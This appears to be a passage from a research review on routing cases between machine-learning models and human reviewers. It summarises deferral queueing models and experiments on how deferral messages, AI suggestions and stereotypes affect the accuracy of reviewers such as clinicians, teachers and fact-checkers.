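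In the earlier example with two kinds of case, the model was wrong on 35% of each kind, and reviewers were wrong on only 10% of the first. If reviewers have time for only 500 reviews, they should spend all of them on the 1,000 cases of the first kind. One more review would then avoid 0.25 errors on average. Wu and colleagues call this value the shadow price of capacity, and an organisation could compare it with the cost of hiring.

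In practice the system has to learn who is good at what while keeping to the shares. To keep to the shares, it maintains a running count for each agent, known as a virtual queue. For an expert with a 10% share, the count rises by 0.9 with each case they get and falls by 0.1 with each case they don't, though never below zero. The system multiplies the count by a constant and subtracts the result from the expert's estimated accuracy. At the paper's setting of 0.5, if both counts start at zero and the expert gets the first case, they will get the next one only if their estimated accuracy on it is more than 45 percentage points above the model's. The penalty then shrinks as other cases go to the model.

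One of the tests used a person's stored classifications of noisy photographs alongside an image-recognition model. The learned assignments produced fewer errors than random assignment that gave the person and the model the same shares of cases. This is a weak comparison, since an ordinary uncertainty band might also beat random assignment. The method also assumes that an expert's accuracy on each type of case doesn't depend on their share of the cases, so an organisation can't use it to find out whether 10% is too much work.

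### When cases have to wait

Content moderation is extremely short of reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in mid-2023, or 4 million per reviewer. In the paper's model, the machine immediately decides whether to leave a post up or remove it, and separately decides whether to queue it for review. The machine's decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post, so a mistake does harm for as long as the post waits. Adding a post to the queue also delays those behind it.

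The usual practice is to review posts whose predicted harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng identify two problems with this. First, predicted harm is an average. One type of post may be borderline but so mild that mistakes hardly matter, while another may be clearly harmful on average but include some posts that it would be a serious mistake to remove. Second, fixed thresholds do not adjust to the queue.

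They illustrate the second problem with a single type of post. One arrives each period, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in that period. Suppose each post is visible for 100 periods and the machine's decision causes an average loss of 1 per period until someone reviews the post. Because all the posts have the same score, a fixed band sends either all of them or none to review. If it sends none, the loss is 100 per post. If it sends all of them, the queue grows by an average of one post every two periods. After about 100 periods, new posts wait longer than they are visible, so reviewers work only on posts that are no longer visible.

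The paper's solution is to admit a post only if the expected loss from not reviewing it, multiplied by a constant, is at least the number of similar posts already waiting. With the paper's constant, the system in this example admits a post when ten or fewer are waiting. About half the posts then get a review, after an average of 22 periods, and the loss falls to about 61 per post. If those reviews involved no waiting, the loss would be 50, the lowest possible.

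Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a similar rule for a language model that can pass questions to experts. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. An expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds. If there were no queue, the model should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. The waiting penalty lowers this threshold to at most 69%. In the final round, the threshold is 69% when the queue is empty and 35% when four questions are waiting.

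The system also has to estimate the model's accuracy, but it gets feedback only on the questions it defers, and only after experts have answered them. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on some kind of answer, it stops deferring those answers and gets no data to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate until enough expert answers have come in. This matters most when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. On one set of medical questions, a version that took the confidence scores at face value had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best method.

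Both queueing models assume that reviewers are always right and that a backlog only delays their answers. The models therefore probably understate the damage from deferring too wide a band of cases.

### Reviewers who change over time

A reviewer's accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to how many cases they have handled. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, assume that the task and the model stay the same while the reviewer's accuracy rises or falls over time. The learning-to-defer rule is unchanged except that it uses the reviewer's current accuracy. Unlike in FALCON, routing doesn't affect the reviewer's later accuracy, so saving the reviewer for harder cases has no benefit.

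One version of the system learns a separate deferral rule for each point in the session. The other uses a neural network with a memory, which also takes as input whether the reviewer's recent answers were right.

One test used the records of 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small photographs. The researchers found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session, and picked three whose accuracy was high for long periods but changed in distinct ways. With simulated reviewers who followed these three accuracy curves, the version with a memory raised the combined accuracy of model and reviewer by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. These gains are for unusual reviewers,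 since fewer than 1% of the labellers declined that much.

Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback on whether the reviewer's recent answers were right reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. An organisation whose reviewers have predictable bad hours might therefore get much of the gain from a timetable. Feedback was more useful when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but a system that has stopped sending cases to a tired reviewer can't detect when they have recovered.

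The chest X-ray test is less encouraging. Mou and colleagues took the shape of the drift from a study of radiology trainees over the working week and scaled it to the range of individual radiologists' accuracy on the same X-ray collection. The resulting changes were too small to affect who should decide, so the researchers amplified them. With the amplified drift, the new method raised a standard measure of diagnostic performance from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers describe the amplified curves as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

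Tracking drift helps only if the reviewer is better than the model at some times and worse at others. If a tired radiologist is still better than the model on a given kind of case, those cases should go to the radiologist all day. Organisations should therefore check whether the reviewer and the model change places in this way before building a system to track drift.

### Copying the machine and altering its inputs

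The reviewers in these deferral models can be slow, tired or out of practice, but they always try to decide the case themselves. Real reviewers who can see the machine's answer can also accept it without checking. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this choice for people who check AI drafts. Time spent on one draft delays everything else in the queue, so a reviewer who wants to minimise the combined harm from errors and delays checks a draft only if its risk of error is high enough, and spends less time on it when the queue is long. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common and add to the congestion, and the risk below which the reviewer passes a draft unread rises from 11% to 33%.

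Copying the model reduces the gain from routing and also corrupts what the system learns. Suppose experts copy the model half the time and are otherwise always right. Model answers that are right 40% of the time would then seem right 70% of the time. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* would stop deferring them even with an empty queue, because its highest threshold is 69%.

The models also take the facts of each case as given. In many offices, the people who decide routed cases also enter some of the information the score depends on. A caseworker with a full queue could record a risk factor differently so that the case falls outside the band. The queue would then be shorter, and the system might widen the band in response. Wu and colleagues leave how people respond to assignment rules for future work, and none of the other deferral models allows a reviewer to influence which cases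 arrive.

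## Experiments on people handed cases the machine declined

Tests of deferral that rely on stored answers assume that reviewers decide deferred cases as they would if there were no model. But reviewers can infer from the handover that the model had low confidence. They might take more care as a result, or they might read the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong. Researchers have tested the assumption on wildlife photographs, hospital patients and Wikipedia claims, with differing results.

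### Four messages about a photograph

Camera traps take a picture when something moves nearby, and about seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal because wind or heat set off the camera. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a routing system for Serengeti camera-trap pictures. A model scores how likely each picture is to contain an animal, and people review only the pictures whose scores fall within an uncertainty band, which the researchers chose to hold about 1% of the total. They estimated that this would cut a month's review from about 109,000 pictures to 1,000, and from 302 hours to three at most.

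The band did pick out cases the model handled poorly. The model was right on 57.7% of the test pictures inside the band, compared with 97.8% of those outside it.

The researchers then recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 deferred pictures. Every participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. Nobody told them that the model had deferred on all 80. Their accuracy was as follows (the right-hand column follows from averages that Bondi and colleagues report):

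| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | About 59% |

Telling people that the machine had deferred raised their accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points, and showing them its prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant. So information about the machine affected people's decisions, and they were most accurate when told only that it had deferred.

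The prediction did harm because people and the model tended to fail on the same pictures. Without any message, people agreed with the model on 70% of the pictures it got right, which left few mistakes for a correct prediction to fix. They agreed with it on only 45% of the pictures it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could sway more answers. Showing the prediction by itself raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the pictures the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

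The net effect therefore depends on how often the model is right. The researchers picked the pictures so that it was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the deferred test pictures. At that rate, the same two effects would nearly cancel, leaving a net loss of about 0.7 points, so the case against showing the prediction is weaker than the experiment's averages suggest.

When participants couldn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Adjusted in the same way to the proportions of the full deferred set, their accuracy was about 60%, only two points above the model's. The Serengeti project's own volunteers, whose answers the researchers used to set the band, were right on 96.1% of pictures in general, but an average like that is a poor guide to how people will do on the pictures a model can't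 classify.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral message helped because people inferred that the picture was hard and concentrated more, but they didn't measure how long anyone spent. If they are right, the benefit may not last in a real queue, where every picture would carry the message. In the experiment only half did, so the message marked those pictures as harder than the rest. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew about the deferral, though the messages otherwise affected them somewhat differently. The researchers don't expect the specific results to hold for other data or more expert reviewers.

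### Clinicians told that the model defers

Unlike a photograph being checked for an animal, a hospital patient may need several answers, and a model can predict some of them while deferring on others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this partial deferral on 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine.

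The researchers prepared 45 cases from the records of patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. Each cause has a standard treatment, so every case involved three yes-or-no treatment decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the true diagnoses.

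Each clinician worked through nine cases in an online survey:

1. They decided the first three without a model.
2. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two groups. In one group, 125 clinicians saw the model's predictions for all three conditions. In the other, 134 saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions most likely to mislead them.
3. Both groups decided six more cases. Three of these included at least one prediction that the second group couldn't see.

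Clinicians in the deferral group first had to confirm that they understood the message. The correct answer was that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

On the conditions for which the model's prediction was withheld from the deferral group, the results were:

| | No model | Prediction shown (mostly wrong) | Model defers |
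|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition whom clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition whom clinicians didn't treat | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Bad predictions led clinicians to give more needless treatments and to miss more needed ones. Deferral eliminated the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed about 11 more when the model deferred than when they had no model. That increase was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% wasn't.

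How much this matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If half of the affected patients need the treatment and a missed treatment is nine times as bad as a needless one, the total harm per 100 decisions, measured in needless treatments, would be about 160 for clinicians without a model, 212 for clinicians shown the bad predictions, and 210 for clinicians told of a deferral. By that measure, withholding the bad predictions would achieve almost nothing. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

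They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the model had found no sign of the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily. Either would make partial deferral riskier than all-or-nothing deferral, because clinicians can compare a blank with the two scores next to it.

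This result calls for caution because the researchers had chosen diagnosis, not treatment, as their main outcome in advance, and the assumption held up much better for diagnosis. Clinicians diagnosed correctly 63% of the time without a model, 53% with the bad predictions and 62% when the model deferred. Missed diagnoses, like missed treatments, rose under deferral, from 39% to 46%, but the increase in missed diagnoses wasn't statistically significant.

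The order of the cases is also a problem. Everyone did the unaided cases first, so the comparison with "no model" is between earlier and later cases, not randomly assigned groups. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, as one would expect if clinicians became less thorough as the survey went on. On the conditions with visible and mostly correct predictions, however, missed treatments fell slightly in the later cases, which makes fatigue a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

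The experiment also favored deferral in one respect, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. About nine in ten of the withheld predictions were therefore wrong. The researchers did this to study how clinicians respond to deferral separately from how well a system chooses when to defer. A real system has to rely on something like its own confidence, so it would withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones, and both mistakes are harmful. Clinicians' accuracy on the other conditions rose from 76% to between 81% and 83% when they saw the model's mostly correct predictions, and they would lose that help whenever the system deferred unnecessarily.

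Even with this near-perfect selection, the overall gain was modest. The withheld predictions made up 28 of the 135 in the study. Weighting accuracy on the withheld and remaining cases accordingly gives about 73% with no model, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. More than half of deferral's lead over showing every prediction comes from decisions where both groups saw the same predictions, so the lead may be partly due to chance.

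Clinicians who said they had used a decision-support tool before seemed to cope better. Their missed treatments rose by only 2 points under deferral, compared with 13 for the others. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers didn't test it for significance because the groups were too small. The 78 experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and any of these differences could explain the result.

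### Automating the confident cases in fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared a complete routing scheme for fact-checking with the alternatives, which neither of the experiments above did. They first measured how people perform at every level of model confidence, used the measurements to choose a confidence band, and then tested that band on new people. They revised their analysis in August 2026.

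The central quantity is a function they call V(x). A calibrated model gives a claim a probability x of being true, a person sees that number and investigates, and V(x) is the probability that the person then classifies the claim correctly. A model deciding alone would pick the likelier answer and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The claim should therefore go to a person when:

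V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

If the reviewer's skill is fixed, the band depends on a single cost of human review. V(x) also accounts for how people react to the score, including whether they ignore it or make less effort because of it. The main assumption is that only the score itself matters, not how the model words it or which other cases the organisation has automated.

If people used the score perfectly, V(x) would never be below the model's own accuracy, since they could copy the model when they had nothing to add. Automating cases can therefore reduce errors only if people give a good score too little weight. Otherwise it only saves time.

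In the first round, in July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 claims drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They saw a score for each claim from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and could search the web. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the model alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but people and the model did well on different claims. When the model scored a claim at 50%, meaning it could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. On claims scored below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied the model, and these two scores became the edges of the band.

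In the second round, in September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 claims, eight under each of five arrangements. The table adds the model's accuracy alone for comparison:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every claim without a score | 68.9% |
| People decide every claim and see the score | 72.3% |
| People decide every claim and see one of three coarse scores | 72.5% |
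| The model decides every claim | 73.3% |
| The model decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without individual scores | 74.7% |
| The model decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with the score | 74.9% |

Routing with the score was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than giving people every claim with a score. Human time, averaged over all claims including the automated ones, fell from about 45 seconds per claim to 20. Compared with full automation, routing avoided 16 errors per 1,000 claims and took about five and a half hours of human work, or roughly 20 minutes per error avoided.

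The measurements from the first round predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements to within 1.6 points. This matters as much as the gain itself, because it suggests that an organisation can measure its reviewers once and then work out a good band without trying dozens. People without a score did slightly better than predicted, probably because the claims on which the model is confident are also a little easier for people.

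### Why people lost to the model on confident cases

People put less effort into claims when the model was confident, spending about 40% less time on a claim it scored at 100% than on one it scored at 50%. This reduced effort explains little of why they did worse than the model. Seeing the score made people's own evidence noticeably worse only for claims the model rated as probably false. For claims with middling scores, seeing the score reduced the time people spent by about one second and did not measurably reduce their accuracy. This is reassuring for routing, since those are the claims people would get.

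The larger problem was overconfidence. Of the claims that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues summarise how people combine evidence with a standard formula, in which s is the probability that a person's own research suggests and p is their final judgement:

log-odds of p = b × (log-odds of x) + c × (log-odds of s)

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the two sources of evidence are independent, and true and false claims are equally common, the ideal weight for each source is 1. Participants gave the model a weight of 0.8 and themselves a weight of 1.6.

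Suppose the model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and a person's own search suggests 30%. Combining these with the ideal weights gives 63%, so the person should answer "true", but the weights participants used give 44%, which would lead them to answer "false". The researchers estimate that correcting participants' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight neglect of the model would have raised it by 0.1.

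Professionals may go wrong for a different reason. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists gave the model a weight of 0.26 and their own judgment a weight of 0.87. In the same example, these weights give 41%, which is also wrong, but because the radiologists distrust the model. Telling people how often they are wrong might help the fact-checkers but not the radiologists. Automating the cases where the model is confident works for both groups because it takes those decisions away from them.

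### How far the fact-checking result carries

This is the strongest experimental support for routing by score band, because real people decided the routed cases and the researchers compared the whole arrangement with full automation and full human review. But the setting was favourable in several ways.

The experiment let participants search the web, which the model couldn't do, and they reported using outside sources for about 63% of the claims. Many reviewers don't have this advantage.

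The task also differed from most review work. Participants judged a few dozen short, politically neutral claims and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They saw the right answer immediately afterwards, whereas caseworkers might not learn for years, if ever, whether they were right. There was no queue, nobody was waiting for a decision, and wrongly marking a claim true had the same consequence as wrongly marking one false.

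The gain also shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of the claims. People would get 13.9% of the claims, down from about 45% with GPT-4o. Routing would beat full automation by only 0.4 points, down from 2.3. These figures are calculated from the 2024 measurements, not from a new experiment. Most of the claims left for people lie near the edges of the band, where people are barely better than the model. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous answers in the dataset.

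### A lopsided queue

A routing rule also determines the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung in about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. Models often have lower confidence on rare categories because they were trained on fewer examples, so the cases sent to reviewers can be a very different mix from the incoming cases.

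The researchers asked 226 participants to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, to see whether the mix of the two types affects how people classify them. Some participants got an even split and others got mostly one type. Those who got mostly one type were less accurate on that type, whether it was smooth or not smooth.

This is the opposite of what happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a rough balance of answers and began to doubt their own judgement after a long run of the same one, as students do when every answer on a test seems to be "B". This explanation is tentative because it comes from exploratory analysis. If it is correct, a reviewer whose queue is 90% harmless cases might start flagging some of them just because so many in a row have seemed harmless.

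Agarwal and colleagues' work suggests that telling reviewers what share of the routed claims are true could improve their accuracy. When they withheld the individual scores, they showed every routed claim with the same figure of 57%, the share of routed claims that were true. For a scheme that automates only the claims likely to be true, they predict 65.3% accuracy on the rest if people adjust their expectations to the new mix, and 61.2% if they judge the claims as if they were unselected. Neither team has tested whether giving reviewers the figure prevents the errors that Pesenti and colleagues found.

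### Whether to disclose the deferral or the prediction

The three main experiments give different answers to the question of whether reviewers decide as if no machine existed:

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they saw on a deferred case | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | 198 online participants | A message that the model had deferred | 58.4% | 61.9% |
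| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians | A deferral on some conditions and predictions on others | 62% (treatment), 63% (diagnosis) | 55% (treatment), 62% (diagnosis) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2,000 online participants | An uncertain score, with no mention of deferral | About 64% | About 64% |

The fact-checkers' results come closest to the assumption. On claims with middling scores, they did about as well with the model's score as without it, but they never saw a message saying that the model had declined to decide. Both experiments that used such a message found that it changed behaviour, but in opposite directions. The difference might be due to expertise, or to the clinicians seeing predictions for other conditions on the same screen. No experiment has varied these two factors separately.

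Only the clinical experiment has separate figures for missed cases and false alarms, and without them the harm would have been easy to overlook in the average. A message that made people more cautious about animals in photographs could have shifted their mistakes in the same way without changing their accuracy much. An organisation testing its own wording should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

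There is little reason to show reviewers the prediction on a deferred case. Showing it lowered accuracy on the wildlife pictures and added 0.2 points in fact-checking, which could easily be chance. The model's suggestions did help the lay participants in the study by Xu and colleagues, but without help these participants were worse than the model on its least certain questions.

The argument for telling reviewers that the machine deferred is less clear. Telling them helped with the photographs, and hiding it may be impractical anyway, since reviewers who receive only the cases the model declined will soon work that out. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of research on teams of people and machines, describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which delegation by an AI improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it. According to Pesenti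 and colleagues, that experiment compared delegated cases with randomly chosen ones, so some of the benefit probably came from people getting cases that suited them. The clinical results suggest that when a model defers on only part of a case, the message needs to make very clear that the question is still open. A tick-box confirming that the reviewer understands doesn't seem to be enough.

Deferral can also change how people treat the machine when it does give advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. They chose at random when to withhold it, so the quality of the advice was the same in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they got when the adviser was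 sometimes silent, apparently because they found it less tiring. People who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less. If an organisation both routes cases to staff and shows them the machine's scores, its most confident staff might therefore become more receptive to the machine and its least confident staff less so.

An organisation could also let reviewers decide when the machine may act, instead of letting the machine decide when to defer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI agents that could answer questions by themselves. A team could silence an agent for the rest of a game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have if they had left their agents on throughout. But 73% of the decisions to silence an agent came later than the best moment, often after the agent had already lost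 the team points, and only 9% came at the right time. This standard was strict because it assumed perfect knowledge of the questions still to come. However, the players learned within seconds whether each answer was right, and most reviewers would have much less feedback for judging the machine.

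## Experiments on people checking a machine's suggestion

Many systems route cases to a reviewer with a proposed answer attached for approval. The reviewer can then err by accepting a wrong suggestion or rejecting a right one, and experimenters have found many instances of both.

How much checking helps depends on how often the suggestions are right. For a yes-or-no decision, let a be the share of suggestions that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and f the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. Checking reduces errors only if:

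(1 − a)c > af

A reviewer who catches 70% of wrong suggestions and rejects 10% of right ones improves on the machine only if it is right less than 87.5% of the time. In the earlier invented example, the model is wrong on 35% of the 2,000 cases in the uncertainty band and on 5% of the other 8,000. The table shows what this reviewer would do to each group, along with a more reluctant reviewer who catches fewer errors but also rejects fewer right answers:

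| | Errors in the 2,000 cases in the band | Errors in the other 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every suggestion | 700 | 400 |
| Catch 70% of wrong ones, reject 10% of right ones | 340 | 880 |
| Catch 60% of wrong ones, reject 5% of right ones | 345 | 540 |

Checking the cases in the band halves the errors there, while checking all the others would add errors. This is a decent argument for routing, but it depends on reviewers spotting errors as well inside the band as outside it. They may not, since people and the model tended to fail on the same wildlife photographs.

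### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), a classic aviation study, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the volunteers were 80 students, half of whom had the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it outperformed those who had it.

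Skitka and her collaborators distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. *Automation*, a study from the same line of research, attributes omission errors to the aid rather than to general complacency, since people without the aid faced the same events. The aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly.

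A reviewer who gets a proposed answer with every case mainly risks commission errors. Omission errors are more likely when the machine suggests nothing. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the clinicians who missed treatments when the model deferred may have made something like an omission error.

### The effort of disagreeing

Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it can mean working out the right answer or writing a justification. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra work changes what people do. They showed 2,784 online participants tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, basing the errors on mistakes that language models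 had made on similar tables.

Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers randomly varied three things:

- Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half were offered a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the top 10% for accuracy.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43%, and participants averaged about 67%. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a meaningful difference to scores. The bonus may have been too small, or the participants may already have been trying as hard as they could.

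People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer right ones. Beck and colleagues found that these participants' overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

So extra effort discouraged both good and bad objections. Whether that is harmful depends on the mix of cases and how bad each kind of mistake is. The reluctant reviewer in the last row of the table above does about as well as the more active one inside the band, and much better outside it. An agency that considers wrongly accepting a suggestion much worse than wrongly rejecting one would still want to make disagreement easy.

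Participants' success also depended on what they had to check. They caught 82% of errors in which the AI had apparently garbled a number, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the rules about which emissions count. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so they don't seem to have hesitated over the errors they missed.

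### A mark that is too harsh or too lenient

Whether the machine's mistake is too harsh or too lenient can also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, with about 20 years' experience on average, to review a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers and a list showing which were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The 5 was either too harsh, because four answers were right and the work deserved an 8, or too lenient, because only one was right and the work deserved a 2. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI.

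The teachers then gave their own mark. Its average distance from the fair mark, in points, was:

| Proposed mark of 5 | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers let more of the harsh mistake stand when they thought an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and where they worked. Without these adjustments, it is 0.20 points, or 14%. The label had no significant effect for the lenient mistake, but that estimate is imprecise. The AI label could have reduced the distance by as much as 0.63 points or increased it by as much as 0.41. In an analysis of both versions together, the label's effect did depend on whether the mistake was harsh or lenient.

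Teachers ended up further from the fair mark in the lenient version, whoever had supposedly proposed the 5, so this result does not mean that they are better at correcting lenient marks. The asymmetry is only in how much the AI label changed their behaviour.

Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show how far from the fair mark they would have been without it. But they had the answers in front of them and were still off by well over a point on average, which suggests that the proposed 5 strongly influenced them, whatever its source. Real reviewers rarely get a checklist, and it isn't clear whether they would defer more without one or rely on their own judgement.

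Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own mark, so the ratings may partly be justifications for that mark. On average, they also rated the human grader's ability above the AI's in both versions, which fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

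If the pattern carries over to welfare offices, reviewers would let a wrongful refusal stand more often when it came from a machine than when it came from a colleague, but this would not be true of wrongful awards. However, nobody in this experiment was deciding a benefit claim, and the teachers' only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers might also accept or reject the same suggestion depending on whom it concerns. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

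The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was about the same whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence. It seriously weakens human review as a safeguard against discrimination, because reviewers would let through the errors they are supposed to catch.

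The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who are much closer to real reviewers. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, but they also showed no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence still comes from members of the public, and the evidence from officials is against it.

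### Professionals who ignored good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan.

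The applicants were real people, 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks for the researchers. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood for job performance. In the other, they decided how much of the return on a borrowed sum to pay back. The professionals' earnings depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done, so they had a reason to choose well.

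About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems to the same small extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Most of them would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The AI's advantage was probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 applicants and it would have done worse on new ones. The professionals also never found out whether their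 choices had been good, and several complained about this in interviews afterwards.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen, because a small push in the same direction on every case adds up. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality. An organisation with a high override rate could therefore wrongly conclude that its staff were correcting the machine's bias.

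The professionals had stated their preferences beforehand, and these affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. The AI's bias seems to have been added to theirs, which isn't quite selective adherence.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and who the reviewers are

These experiments seem to contradict one another because the researchers measured reliance against different baselines. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who didn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, like Goulas and colleagues, compared a machine's advice with identical advice from a person. In that comparison, someone who follows bad advice equally from both sources shows no automation bias, even though they have followed a machine against the evidence. Gaudeul and colleagues compared people's choices with a policy of always following the machine. The same reviewer could count as too trusting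 in the first comparison, neutral in the second and too sceptical in the third.

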